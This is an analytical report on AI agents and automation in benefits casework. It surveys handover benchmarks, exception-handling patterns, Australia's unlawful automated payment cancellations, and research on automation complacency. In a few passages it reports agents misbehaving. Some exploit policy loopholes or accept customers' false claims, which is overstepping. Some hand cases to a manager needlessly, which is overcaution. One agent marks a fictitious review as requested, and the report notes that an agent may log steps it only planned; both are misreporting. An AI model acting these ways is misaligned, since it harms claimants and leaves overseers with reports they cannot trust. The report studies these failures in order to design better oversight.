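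These scores measure whether an agent completes a task, not whether it recognises one it should hand over. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions, such as answering a question about "the highest referral bonus" as if it concerned only credit cards. In another 4%, agents accepted what customers told them without checking. For example, when a customer claimed that the bank had approved all his disputes, many agents went ahead with the refunds although the system still showed a dispute under review. Sierra noticed that GPT-5.5 would look up the escalation procedure when a customer became frustrated, while weaker models stuck to their original plan, but it doesn't say how often this happened.

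*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) is a closer test of unfamiliar requests. Cao searched the airline and retail policies of an earlier version, τ²-bench, for passages that are silent, ambiguous or contradictory. The airline policy, for example, prohibits changing a basic economy flight but doesn't mention cancelling it and booking another. GPT-5 most often looked for a workaround in such gaps, Kimi K2 Thinking tended to refuse, and Mistral Large 3 was the least consistent. The three models succeeded in 37% of attempts on the seven airline tasks with a gap, compared with 51% on the other 43 tasks.

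The 37% partly reflects the answer key, which accepts only one reading of an unclear rule. In one task all 12 attempts failed because the agents read a clause more strictly than the person who wrote the key. In Sierra's later revision, two tasks that depend on the same clause have opposite answers. But an office has a problem even if every reading is defensible, because two claimants in the same position can get different decisions.

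The retail policy also had gaps, but they did no harm. The retail software performs 32 checks and rejects steps that don't fit the state of the order, so agents could never act on an ambiguous rule. The airline software performs only 18 checks and leaves some eligibility rules to the agent. Cao warns that the airline policy is also more complicated, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the checks. The comparison still suggests that validation rules remain useful when an agent does the work.

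*Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly argues that whether information is missing should depend on the fields an operation requires, and not just on how the model interprets the request. If an agent can't tell whether a step worked, it should check, and hand the case over if it still can't tell.

### Stopping at the right time

An agent that hands over every case is no use either, so *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is fine to carry out, and the other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a file marked 2024 that a registry lists as 2025. An agent scores only if it completes the first task and stops or asks a question in the second, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half.

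Some agents stopped too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight and then reported that they couldn't find a suitable seat. In casework, an agent might close a claim before detecting that it can't open the replacement.

The newest models in that test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better. Evidence on the models of late 2026 is less direct. Artificial Analysis tested them on 657 simulated business workflows, including finance, HR and customer support. GPT-6 Astra met every objective without breaking a prohibition in 41.6% of the workflows, Claude Fable 5.1 in 32.1% and Claude Opus 5 in 28.3%. A workflow can fail this test for many reasons other than a missed handover.

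*PersonaChatBench* (2026) found the opposite problem in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The simulation's policy lets customers go to a manager only after a refusal, but the model offered a manager to a simulated customer who had already got what she wanted and asked for the reason behind the decision. On 41 such items, 31.2% of its conversations with this type of customer ended in a handover, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. The cases were the same, so the customer's behaviour caused the extra handovers. An office that sees many handovers can't assume its agent is identifying the unfamiliar cases.

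### Too rigid or too narrow

A policy can cover a case and still produce a result that most caseworkers would avoid, such as refusing a claim because the evidence arrived a day late when the claimant was in hospital. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), by DiSorbo and colleagues, found that language models tended to apply a policy rigidly in situations where people would make an exception. Training the models on people's explanations as well as their yes-or-no decisions brought them closer to human judgement.

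The scenarios were controlled and simpler than real policy exceptions, and the models are now old. According to the study, rigidity may still be better when an exception would have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. That applies to much of a benefits office's work. An agent there shouldn't invent an exception for the claimant who was in hospital, but it could recognise that she has a good reason and pass her case to someone with authority to accept it.

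An agent may also leave out a warning sign because its task didn't ask for it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested models on 64 written radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in only 8% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

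Newer models differed widely on a smaller set of 24 scenarios. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding in its usable answers to the narrower requests, though only nine scenarios gave a valid comparison for the nodule work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of its answers, even when instructed to report only the nodule.

A second model can help by checking for critical omissions. In Shin's test, a second model compared each narrow report with the original description and caught the omitted finding in all 24 scenarios. It also raised three false alerts in 24 scenarios that had nothing else to find, which would create a lot of extra work in an office with thousands of ordinary cases. The study is a single-author preprint that used invented scenarios and had language models grade the answers. But an agent instructed to decide only the burial and plot allowances could omit a transport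 receipt in the same way.

### Complaints, bank fraud and live customers

In a complaint, the unusual part of the case may emerge only if the agent asks. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built a simulation with 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to companies on X. The simulated customer starts with part of the story and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. Another model scores the conversation from 1 to 5 for how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how fair the outcome was.

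GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, with average scores between 3.4 and 3.8 depending on the industry. Agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and they did much better when they had all the facts from the start. Much of this weakness didn't show in customer acceptance rates. In the airline complaints, simulated customers accepted GPT-5's resolution about 95% of the time, although its average score was only 3.5. The study doesn't measure whether agents passed the right complaints to a person, but an agent that settles a complaint early may never detect that it was unusual.

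*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate language-model agent checks for customers who need another route, for example because they seem vulnerable or want to end the chat. When the bank tested these handovers directly, more than 90% were appropriate (precision), and the agent made more than 90% of those it should have made (recall). But the tests used prepared trigger phrases, so they measured whether the agent recognised expected exceptions, meaning situations the bank had already listed.

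NatWest tested how well the agent sorted reports using about 3,000 synthetic cases based on transcripts of real calls. With GPT-5, the agent classified them 30.6% more accurately than the old phone menu. When the bank's experts tried the system, the average gain was 16%. The paper doesn't give either system's absolute accuracy or any results from live customers.

Live trials show whether an agent works with real customers, but they rarely examine unfamiliar cases separately. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a March 2026 trial that randomly assigned about 2,700 users to the old or new version of an assistant. The new version offered to connect users to a person in 2.5% of its replies, compared with 9.6% for the old version. The rate at which users reached a person was nearly the same, at 8.2% with the new version and 8.6% with the old. The paper presents this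 as evidence that the new version escalates often enough. The evidence would be more convincing if it showed that the users who needed a person reached one.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a larger change. Over eight days, the share of automated service was 80.8% with a new customer-support agent, compared with 63.3% with an older bot that followed fixed procedures. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's conversations they reviewed, against 25.9% of the bot's, and a separate review found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments. So a system can hand fewer cases to people and still make fewer errors, at least when it replaces a poor one. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%, though customers who don't notice an error have no reason to do so.

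## Stopping a case and handing it to a person

Flagging a case doesn't stop it. Its next steps are usually scheduled already, and they go ahead unless something holds them.

Lenders in Australia have 21 days to respond when a borrower reports hardship and asks for relief on repayments. Because of a fault in its online process, the bank Westpac responded late or not at all to 229 customers, Prihartono reports in *ASIC Watch* (2026). Many were dealing with serious illness, domestic violence or the loss of a job. Westpac failed to put the cases on hold while customers waited. Some of their debts went to outside collectors, and some customers got adverse entries in their credit files. The Federal Court ordered Westpac to pay A$26 million, on top of the A$1.7 million the bank had spent on putting things right.

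### Holding and undoing

The workflow first has to suspend the step in doubt, then hold every trigger that depends on its result. For the tenant described earlier, whose review form went to her old address, suspending the review doesn't help if her claim will still close a fixed number of days after the form went out, so the hold has to stop that countdown too. Other triggers should keep running, because the office still needs to record any changes she reports while her case waits, such as a new baby.

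When a case is stopped, some steps will already have happened. Software can restore a database entry to its earlier state, but it can't undo a letter that somebody has read or a month that a family has gone without a payment. These need a compensating step, such as a correction, a payment of arrears or a call to another agency that acted on the wrong data. Designers have to prepare one for each action that has effects outside the office, because the software's undo function won't reverse those effects.

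### The exception-handling patterns

Russell and colleagues turned these choices into a system. They start with five kinds of event that software can detect. The casework examples in the table are invented.

| Event | Example in casework |
|---|---|
| A task fails | The software can't open an attachment |
| A deadline passes | Nobody has decided the claim by its due date |
| A person or a piece of data is unavailable | The only officer who can approve the claim is on leave |
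| A signal arrives from outside | The death registry reports that the claimant has died |
| A constraint breaks | A proposed payment is above the legal maximum |

For each event, the designer answers three questions, one of which is what to do with the task. There are 15 options, and which ones apply depends on whether the task is waiting for somebody to take it, assigned to somebody or under way. They include carrying on, restarting, giving the task to someone else, marking it as failed and marking it as complete. Marking an unfinished task as complete is risky in casework because the next tasks then start as if somebody had done the work.

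The designer also decides whether the system should continue the case, remove its remaining tasks, or remove the remaining tasks of every case in the same process. The last choice is whether to do nothing about the effects so far, roll them back, or compensate for them. This gives 15 × 3 × 3 = 135 possible patterns, though not all make sense for every event.

In one example, a warehouse worker misses the deadline for picking an order's goods. The system suspends the task and assigns it to somebody else. A compensation step then checks whether the order can still leave within 48 hours and, if not, credits the customer's account with a small amount. In another example, a credit check fails to run. The system tries again if the order needs credit of $100 or more, and otherwise skips the check. Benefits offices could also base their rules on the stakes.

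The 135 patterns don't include suspending the rest of a case, though casework often needs this. Russell and colleagues add suspension only in the graphical language they propose for drawing the routines. Of the five kinds of event, only missed deadlines had widespread support among the eight commercial workflow systems and languages they examined, and none could handle an unavailable person or piece of data. That survey is 20 years old, but an office buying workflow software can still ask whether it handles each of the five.

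### Who pays for the delay

The person who has to act on a suspended case may be busy, so the office needs a default for what happens to the case in the meantime.

| Default | While the case waits | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The next scheduled step goes ahead | The claimant, if that step is wrong |
| Pause | Nothing moves, including payments | The claimant, who goes without money |
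| Pay meanwhile | The decision waits but payments go on | The office, or an ineligible claimant who later has to repay |

With the first two defaults, the office loses little by letting cases wait. If it pays claimants while they wait, it loses money on ineligible claimants every week, so it has a reason to clear the queue.

A rough calculation helps with the choice between pausing and paying. Let $q$ be the chance that the claimant is eligible, $h$ the harm from withholding £1 from an eligible person, and $r$ the share of overpayments that the office recovers. If payments and delays are about the same for everyone, paying meanwhile does less damage when

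$$qh > (1-q)(1-r).$$

About 59% of the claimants whose payments HMRC suspended in its child benefit rollout were eligible. Continuing to pay them all would have been better even if HMRC had recovered none of the overpayments and withholding £1 from an eligible claimant did only £1 of harm. For each £1 of payments, suspension would have done 59p of harm, while continuing to pay would have lost 41p. If only 10% had been eligible, continuing to pay would have been better only if each £1 withheld from them did more than £9 of harm, or more than £4.50 if HMRC recovered half the overpayments.

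If payments continue while a case is stopped, claimants have less reason to answer a letter, and a family that turns out to be ineligible may face a large debt. Paying by default also doesn't suit a single large payment to a suspected fraudster, who may disappear with the money. So the default needs an end date, and what happens on that date should depend on who is late. If the claimant hasn't replied, the office can try another way of reaching her. If the office hasn't acted, the case should go to somebody more senior. A step that is hard to reverse, such as selling a debt, shouldn't go ahead just because a deadline has passed.

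### When an agent's plan is at fault

Russell and colleagues' routines are for processes whose steps are known in advance. An AI agent plans some of its own steps, so the step that fails may not be the one that caused the trouble. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to agents. It lists 36 types of exception, compiled from 55 studies and grouped by the part of the system they affect, such as the agent's goal, its memory, a tool or another agent. The list also shows whether each type arises while the agent is planning, acting or both.

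When something fails, a classifier identifies the type of exception and looks up a handling pattern. Each of the 48 patterns has three parts: an immediate response, such as trying again or asking for clarification; a decision on whether to continue, skip the step or abort; and a way to repair the effects. These parts correspond closely to the three questions of Russell and colleagues. If the pattern doesn't work, the case goes to a person, another agent or a backup module.

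The evaluation consists of one scenario. The researchers asked AutoPR, an open-source agent that proposes changes to software on GitHub, to add a reviewer to its proposal. They worded the request so that the agent was likely to make a particular mistake, and it did, planning to rewrite a protected file. GitHub rejected the change. Retrying couldn't help, so the next stage traced the file's name from the error message back to the agent's original plan. A new prompt ruled out changes to protected files, and the agent's second plan succeeded.

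This usefully shows that an error message can be traced back to a faulty plan. But the researchers did the work of SHIELDA's logging component by hand. GitHub rejected the change before it took effect, so there was nothing to undo, and the test didn't cover compensation. The permission error didn't quite fit any of the 36 types, so the researchers put it under the closest one. The process also began with an error message, which a silent error doesn't produce.

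The successful ending is also odd, because the reviewer's account was fictitious. In the second plan, the agent created a text file asking this account for a review and updated the project's README file to show that a review had been requested. Zhou and colleagues count the original goal as fulfilled, although no real reviewer could have received the request. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a note on file that the office had asked a claimant for evidence, when she had received no letter.

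### Duties that come after the action

A check that runs just before an action can't catch that kind of failure. Suppose a phone company's agent helps a customer pay an overdue bill and must then confirm that the payment arrived. A check before the payment request can establish that the customer agreed to pay. If the agent then takes her word that she has paid and ends the chat, it attempts no further action, so the check doesn't run again.

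Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) show in *POLICYGUIDE* that a check can protect a procedure only if it runs at every point where the agent might first depart from it. They found that steps that must happen in a certain order make up 54% of the telecom policy in the customer-service test τ²-bench, but less than 5% of the airline and retail policies.

The PolicyGuide system turns a policy into a map of steps. Before each of the agent's replies, a second language model traces every open request through the map from its last recorded position, stops at the first step that lacks evidence and sends the agent instructions for that step. A customer's words are enough to show consent, but a software tool must confirm facts such as eligibility.

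The researchers compared it with PolicyGuard, an earlier system that runs a check only when the agent is about to change a record. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent using GPT-5.4 completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Domain | No check | Check before a change | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

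PolicyGuide's big gain is in telecom, where the order of steps matters most. It makes almost no difference in retail. In the airline tasks where the agent had to avoid a forbidden change, the simpler check did better, with 100% against PolicyGuide's 91.7%. An office would want both, since a map of the procedure doesn't replace a firm check before an irreversible step.

PolicyGuide is also only advisory. It blocks the first unauthorised change, but if the agent ignores the advice and tries again before the customer's next message, the change goes through. A hold on somebody's benefit has to stay in place until a person releases it.

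### How Australia cancelled payments without the required decision

In Australia, an official examined each case before the software cancelled a payment, but the software did not let the official make the decision that the law required.

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises unemployed people on income support who miss compulsory tasks such as job applications and appointments. They get demerits for missed tasks, and enough of these can put them in the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two, and the third leads to cancellation. The person then loses four weeks' money and has to apply again. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and a separate agency, Services Australia, runs the payments.

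The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains what went wrong at a job seeker's third failure. An official at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Under the law, the payment "must" stop or shrink if they did not. When the official recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment immediately.

On 8 April 2022, a new law changed "must" to "may". Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. It might not be if somebody had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. But nobody changed the software, so recording the failure still triggered the cancellation without officials considering whether it was the right response.

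DEWR believed that the new law only reflected existing practice. Its policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss the draft. DEWR replied that the bill wasn't meant to change any processes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of further concerns. Quality checks also missed the problem because both agencies assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, so a cancellation without the extra decision looked normal.

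Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning, without a public announcement. The Ombudsman wasn't sure that DEWR should have stopped at the first warning, but concluded that DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft. By applying the "continue" default to a whole programme, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers.

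The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but 16% of the employment service's users. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, an average of roughly A$1,445 each. Nobody knows how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances.

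After the pause began, another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a rule it had missed, which applies to job seekers who don't get back in touch within four weeks. DEWR paused that rule on 24 September 2024. In March 2025 it paused cancellations for people who had lost a job through their own behaviour, then payment reductions for repeated failures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not investigate the four-week rule, but it cites an analysis in The Guardian that found more than 300,000 people had payments illegally cancelled in connection with it.

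Payments in the Penalty Zone also stop automatically while officials are still looking into a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that job seekers ideally get five days to get back in touch or explain themselves before their payments stop, so they would still be paid during that time.

In December 2025, DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that a person would consider each job seeker's circumstances before any payment was reduced or cancelled. It also said that penalties would not resume until it could show that the process was lawful. On 19 October 2026, DEWR announced that cancellations would return a week later, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) by the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group. The group says there were more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in one year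 before the pause.

Whether DEWR has kept its promise is in dispute. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) claims the system can again cancel payments without human oversight. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups have warned of unresolved legal concerns.

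### What the person needs to know

Officials did consider whether there was a reasonable excuse, but even that depended on information from elsewhere. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the private job agencies that work with job seekers passed too little of this information to Services Australia. For example, an official can't take account of an illness that only the job agency knows about.

A handover should therefore cover what the system knows, what it couldn't settle, what it has already done, when somebody has to act, and who may depart from the rule. Take the claimant from earlier whose evidence arrived a day late because she was in hospital, and suppose it was proof of her rent. A poor note might read:

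> Annual review. Evidence received late. Claimant states illness. Payment suspended. Recommend closure. Please review.

Everything in it is true, apart from the recommendation, which is a matter of opinion. But "late" could mean a day or a year, and the reader has to go through the whole file to find out. The recommendation also gives the reader an answer before the facts, which invites automation bias. A good note for the same case would contain this:

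| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| What the system knows | The evidence was due on Monday 2 March and arrived on Tuesday 3 March. The rent matches our records. The claimant writes that she was in hospital from 16 February to 1 March. |
| What it couldn't settle | Is the hospital stay a good reason for the delay? We have no hospital document and haven't asked for one. |
| What it has already done | It posted a reminder to her home on 20 February. It suspended her payment early on 3 March and notified the council tax team, which stopped her discount. It has put the closure planned for 2 April on hold. |
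| Deadline | Wednesday 11 March, 5 p.m., for the payment on Friday 13 March. If nobody decides by then, the payment goes out and the case moves to the duty manager. |
| Authority | A caseworker can restart the payment and ask for proof. Only a team leader can accept late evidence. |

This note separates the claimant's account from what the office has confirmed. It also shows that the reminder probably reached an empty home, and that restarting the payment won't bring back the council tax discount, so somebody has to contact the other team.

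The team leader also needs a way to use her authority. Australian officials had the legal power to let a job seeker keep a payment, but the system cancelled it as soon as they recorded the failure. Her screen needs an option to accept late evidence, and the claim must stay open until she decides.

If an AI agent writes the note, the list of completed steps should come from the system's log of letters, payments and messages. The agent may write that it sent a reminder when it only planned to.

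## Why people stop checking automation that is usually right

The team leader who reads that note learns from it that the case is unusual and why the system stopped it. Reviewers who approve routine proposals get no such warning. Psychologists have studied people in a similar position since the 1940s, mostly at radar screens, in cockpits and in industrial control rooms.

### Bainbridge's argument

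*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. It mainly covers industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. In casework, those tasks are handling the cases the system hands over and noticing the ones it should have handed over.

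Operators also lose their skills when they mostly watch the automation. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time watching the automation, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. A benefits office could have the same problem if its senior reviewers learned the job on thousands of ordinary claims that the software now decides.

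Operators also lose track of what is going on. Someone who runs a process by hand gradually builds up a set of predictions and decisions about it. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer starts without those predictions and decisions.

Just watching and calling for help if needed can be harder than it seems. Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

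When a company installs a computer because it decides better than people, the operator checking it can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because human judgement wasn't good enough to make those decisions in the first place. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, since they give operators the least practice.

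Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the field's standard remedies of training, procedures and design can also make a problem worse.

Some of Bainbridge's premises apply to casework better than others. The loss of skill seems likely wherever software takes over the ordinary cases. The loss of awareness matters less, because a caseworker can usually read the file before deciding, whereas a pilot may have only seconds. The task isn't impossible if the reviewer has information that the software lacks. For example, a reviewer who is no better than the software at applying the burial rules can still see a transport charge on a receipt that the software can't read.

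She overstates the claim about attention. In the experiments she cites, by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people missed more signals after the first half-hour but still detected most of them. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025), a theoretical commentary with no new experiment, defends the more modest claim that perfect vigilance is impossible.

### Three tasks at once

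Bainbridge made a good argument and gave examples, but she ran no experiment of her own. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance.

Their participants did three tasks in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a marker on target, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady, and watched engine gauges for faults. An automated routine did most of the gauge monitoring, but participants were supposed to notice and respond to any fault it missed.

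For some groups, the routine consistently dealt with either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) of the 16 faults in every ten minutes. For the other groups, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught about 82% of the faults it missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed the same. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The routine missed the same number of faults on average in both arrangements, so the number of failures can't explain the gap. Something about steady performance made people look away or look less carefully.

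In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So people could see the faults, but missed them when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel tanks. This also counts against Bainbridge's claim about watching, though not decisively, because her claim is about screens on which very little happens, and here the automated routine missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes.

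In the invented office from the first section, only one proposal in 90 is wrong. Bailey and Scerbo came closer to that error rate in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (2007), which compared automation that was 87% reliable with automation that was 98% reliable. Participants were worse at detecting the failures of the more reliable system. Such systems are hard to study in a laboratory because a participant may see only one or two failures in an hour, and a single hit or miss is little evidence of how well that person checks.

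### When the aid is silent, and when it is wrong

The experiment on engine gauges tested only omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's best-known experiment, published in 1999, also tested commission errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed one button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

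| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid noticed 59% of the six unannounced events, while those without it noticed 97%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the first figure, which doesn't match the averages.) Both percentages are based on a lenient standard, since any response to an event, even the wrong one, counted as noticing it.

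Students also made commission errors, following nearly two-thirds of the wrong instructions even though the correct information was on the same screen, and 23% of the students followed all six.

Even so, the group with the aid did better overall. It gained about 11 correct responses on the events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the events that the aid got wrong. An office that measured only total accuracy would see a real improvement but miss the losses. In a benefits office, those losses would fall on particular people, often the ones with unusual circumstances.

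Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain the errors. On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still relied on it too much to notice what it missed. But students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did follow fewer of them (correlation −0.44). Skitka claims the opposite, that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this doesn't fit the correlations as labeled in the report. Students who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

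In a follow-up experiment, Skitka tried several ways to help people catch an automated aid's mistakes. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the others worked in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. The researchers told some students that they could check the instructions and others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

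Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" made a difference. Only the explanation of the errors helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check. Those told they must check averaged 3.31, which wasn't a significant improvement. None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One possible reason is that a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people no moment at which to check. Pairs might have done better if the second person hadn't had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

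### The attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains both complacency and automation bias with a model based on attention. How much attention people give to an automated task depends on how reliable and consistent the system is, how busy they are, and their attitudes to technology. If they give it too little, they may look at the underlying information less often, or look at it without taking it in.

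Light checking has no consequences as long as the automation is right, so people learn that it is enough and check even less. They become more careful again if they notice a failure, but a silent error doesn't have that effect because nobody notices it.

People sometimes look at information without taking it in, which helps to explain some otherwise puzzling errors. In studies by Manzey's group, people used a fault-diagnosis aid while supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Some of them called up every reading they needed to see that a diagnosis was wrong, then accepted it anyway. A record that a reviewer opened the funeral receipt would therefore not prove that the reviewer had taken in what it said.

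According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. In one of the studies it covers, pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience detected more automation failures than people who weren't pilots, but both groups showed the effect. In another, all the pilots who received a false alert telling them to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they wouldn't act on such an alert. An office that asks its reviewers whether they always check the file may likewise get answers that don't match what they do.

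The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is fair if preventing it means eliminating it. But in Skitka's study, explaining the errors to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, which would matter a great deal in an office with thousands of proposals. The effect also depends on the type of training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), compared people who had seen an aid fail during training with people who had only heard that it might. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though some people in the study still followed a wrong one.

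The model organises these findings well, but it can't predict how many errors a particular group of reviewers will miss, because it doesn't specify how much attention falls as reliability rises.

### How much the software decides

Offices can choose how much of the work the software does before a person sees it. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey studied the effects of this choice in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), which combines 18 experiments. They divided the work into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher if a system does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages.

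A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. But people did worse when the automation failed, and they knew less about what was going on. The harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the burial claim, software would make that change if it went from highlighting a $735 transport charge to proposing to pay nothing for transport.

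The trade-off may be weaker in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that it did not appear among professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room. Professionals know their plant far better than students know a simulation they have just learned. But an office that hires reviewers after automating the ordinary cases may end up with people whose experience is closer to that of the students.

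### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even without automation, people are also more likely to miss something because it is rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which people searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons.

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed |
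|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Part of the explanation is that people give up sooner when they seldom find anything. They also need more convincing before they say that something is there, which can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a reviewer sees a suspicious detail, $e$, in a proposal. Let $p$ be the prevalence of wrong proposals, $c_q$ the cost of querying a right one and $c_w$ the cost of letting a wrong one through. Querying the proposal is worthwhile if

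$$\frac{P(e \mid \text{wrong})}{P(e \mid \text{right})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_w}.$$

If half the proposals are wrong and a missed error does as much harm as a needless query, a detail justifies a query when it is more common in wrong proposals than in right ones. In a hypothetical office with 8,900 right proposals and 100 wrong ones, the detail has to be 89 times as common in wrong proposals, so even an ideal reviewer would let a larger share of the errors through. The threshold returns to its earlier level only if a missed error does 89 times as much harm as a needless query.

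Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. This suggested that many of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied with *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), which found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers.

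Results from radiology also differ. Gur and colleagues, in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on how well readers told normal and abnormal images apart. But their accuracy measure doesn't show whether readers had become more reluctant to call an image abnormal, which is part of the low-prevalence effect.

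The best evidence from real work is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The effect therefore occurs even among experts when lives are at stake. Reading a claim file is different from searching an image, though, so the size of the effect may differ.

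For an office, the unwelcome implication is that better software can make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

### Is it complacency at all?

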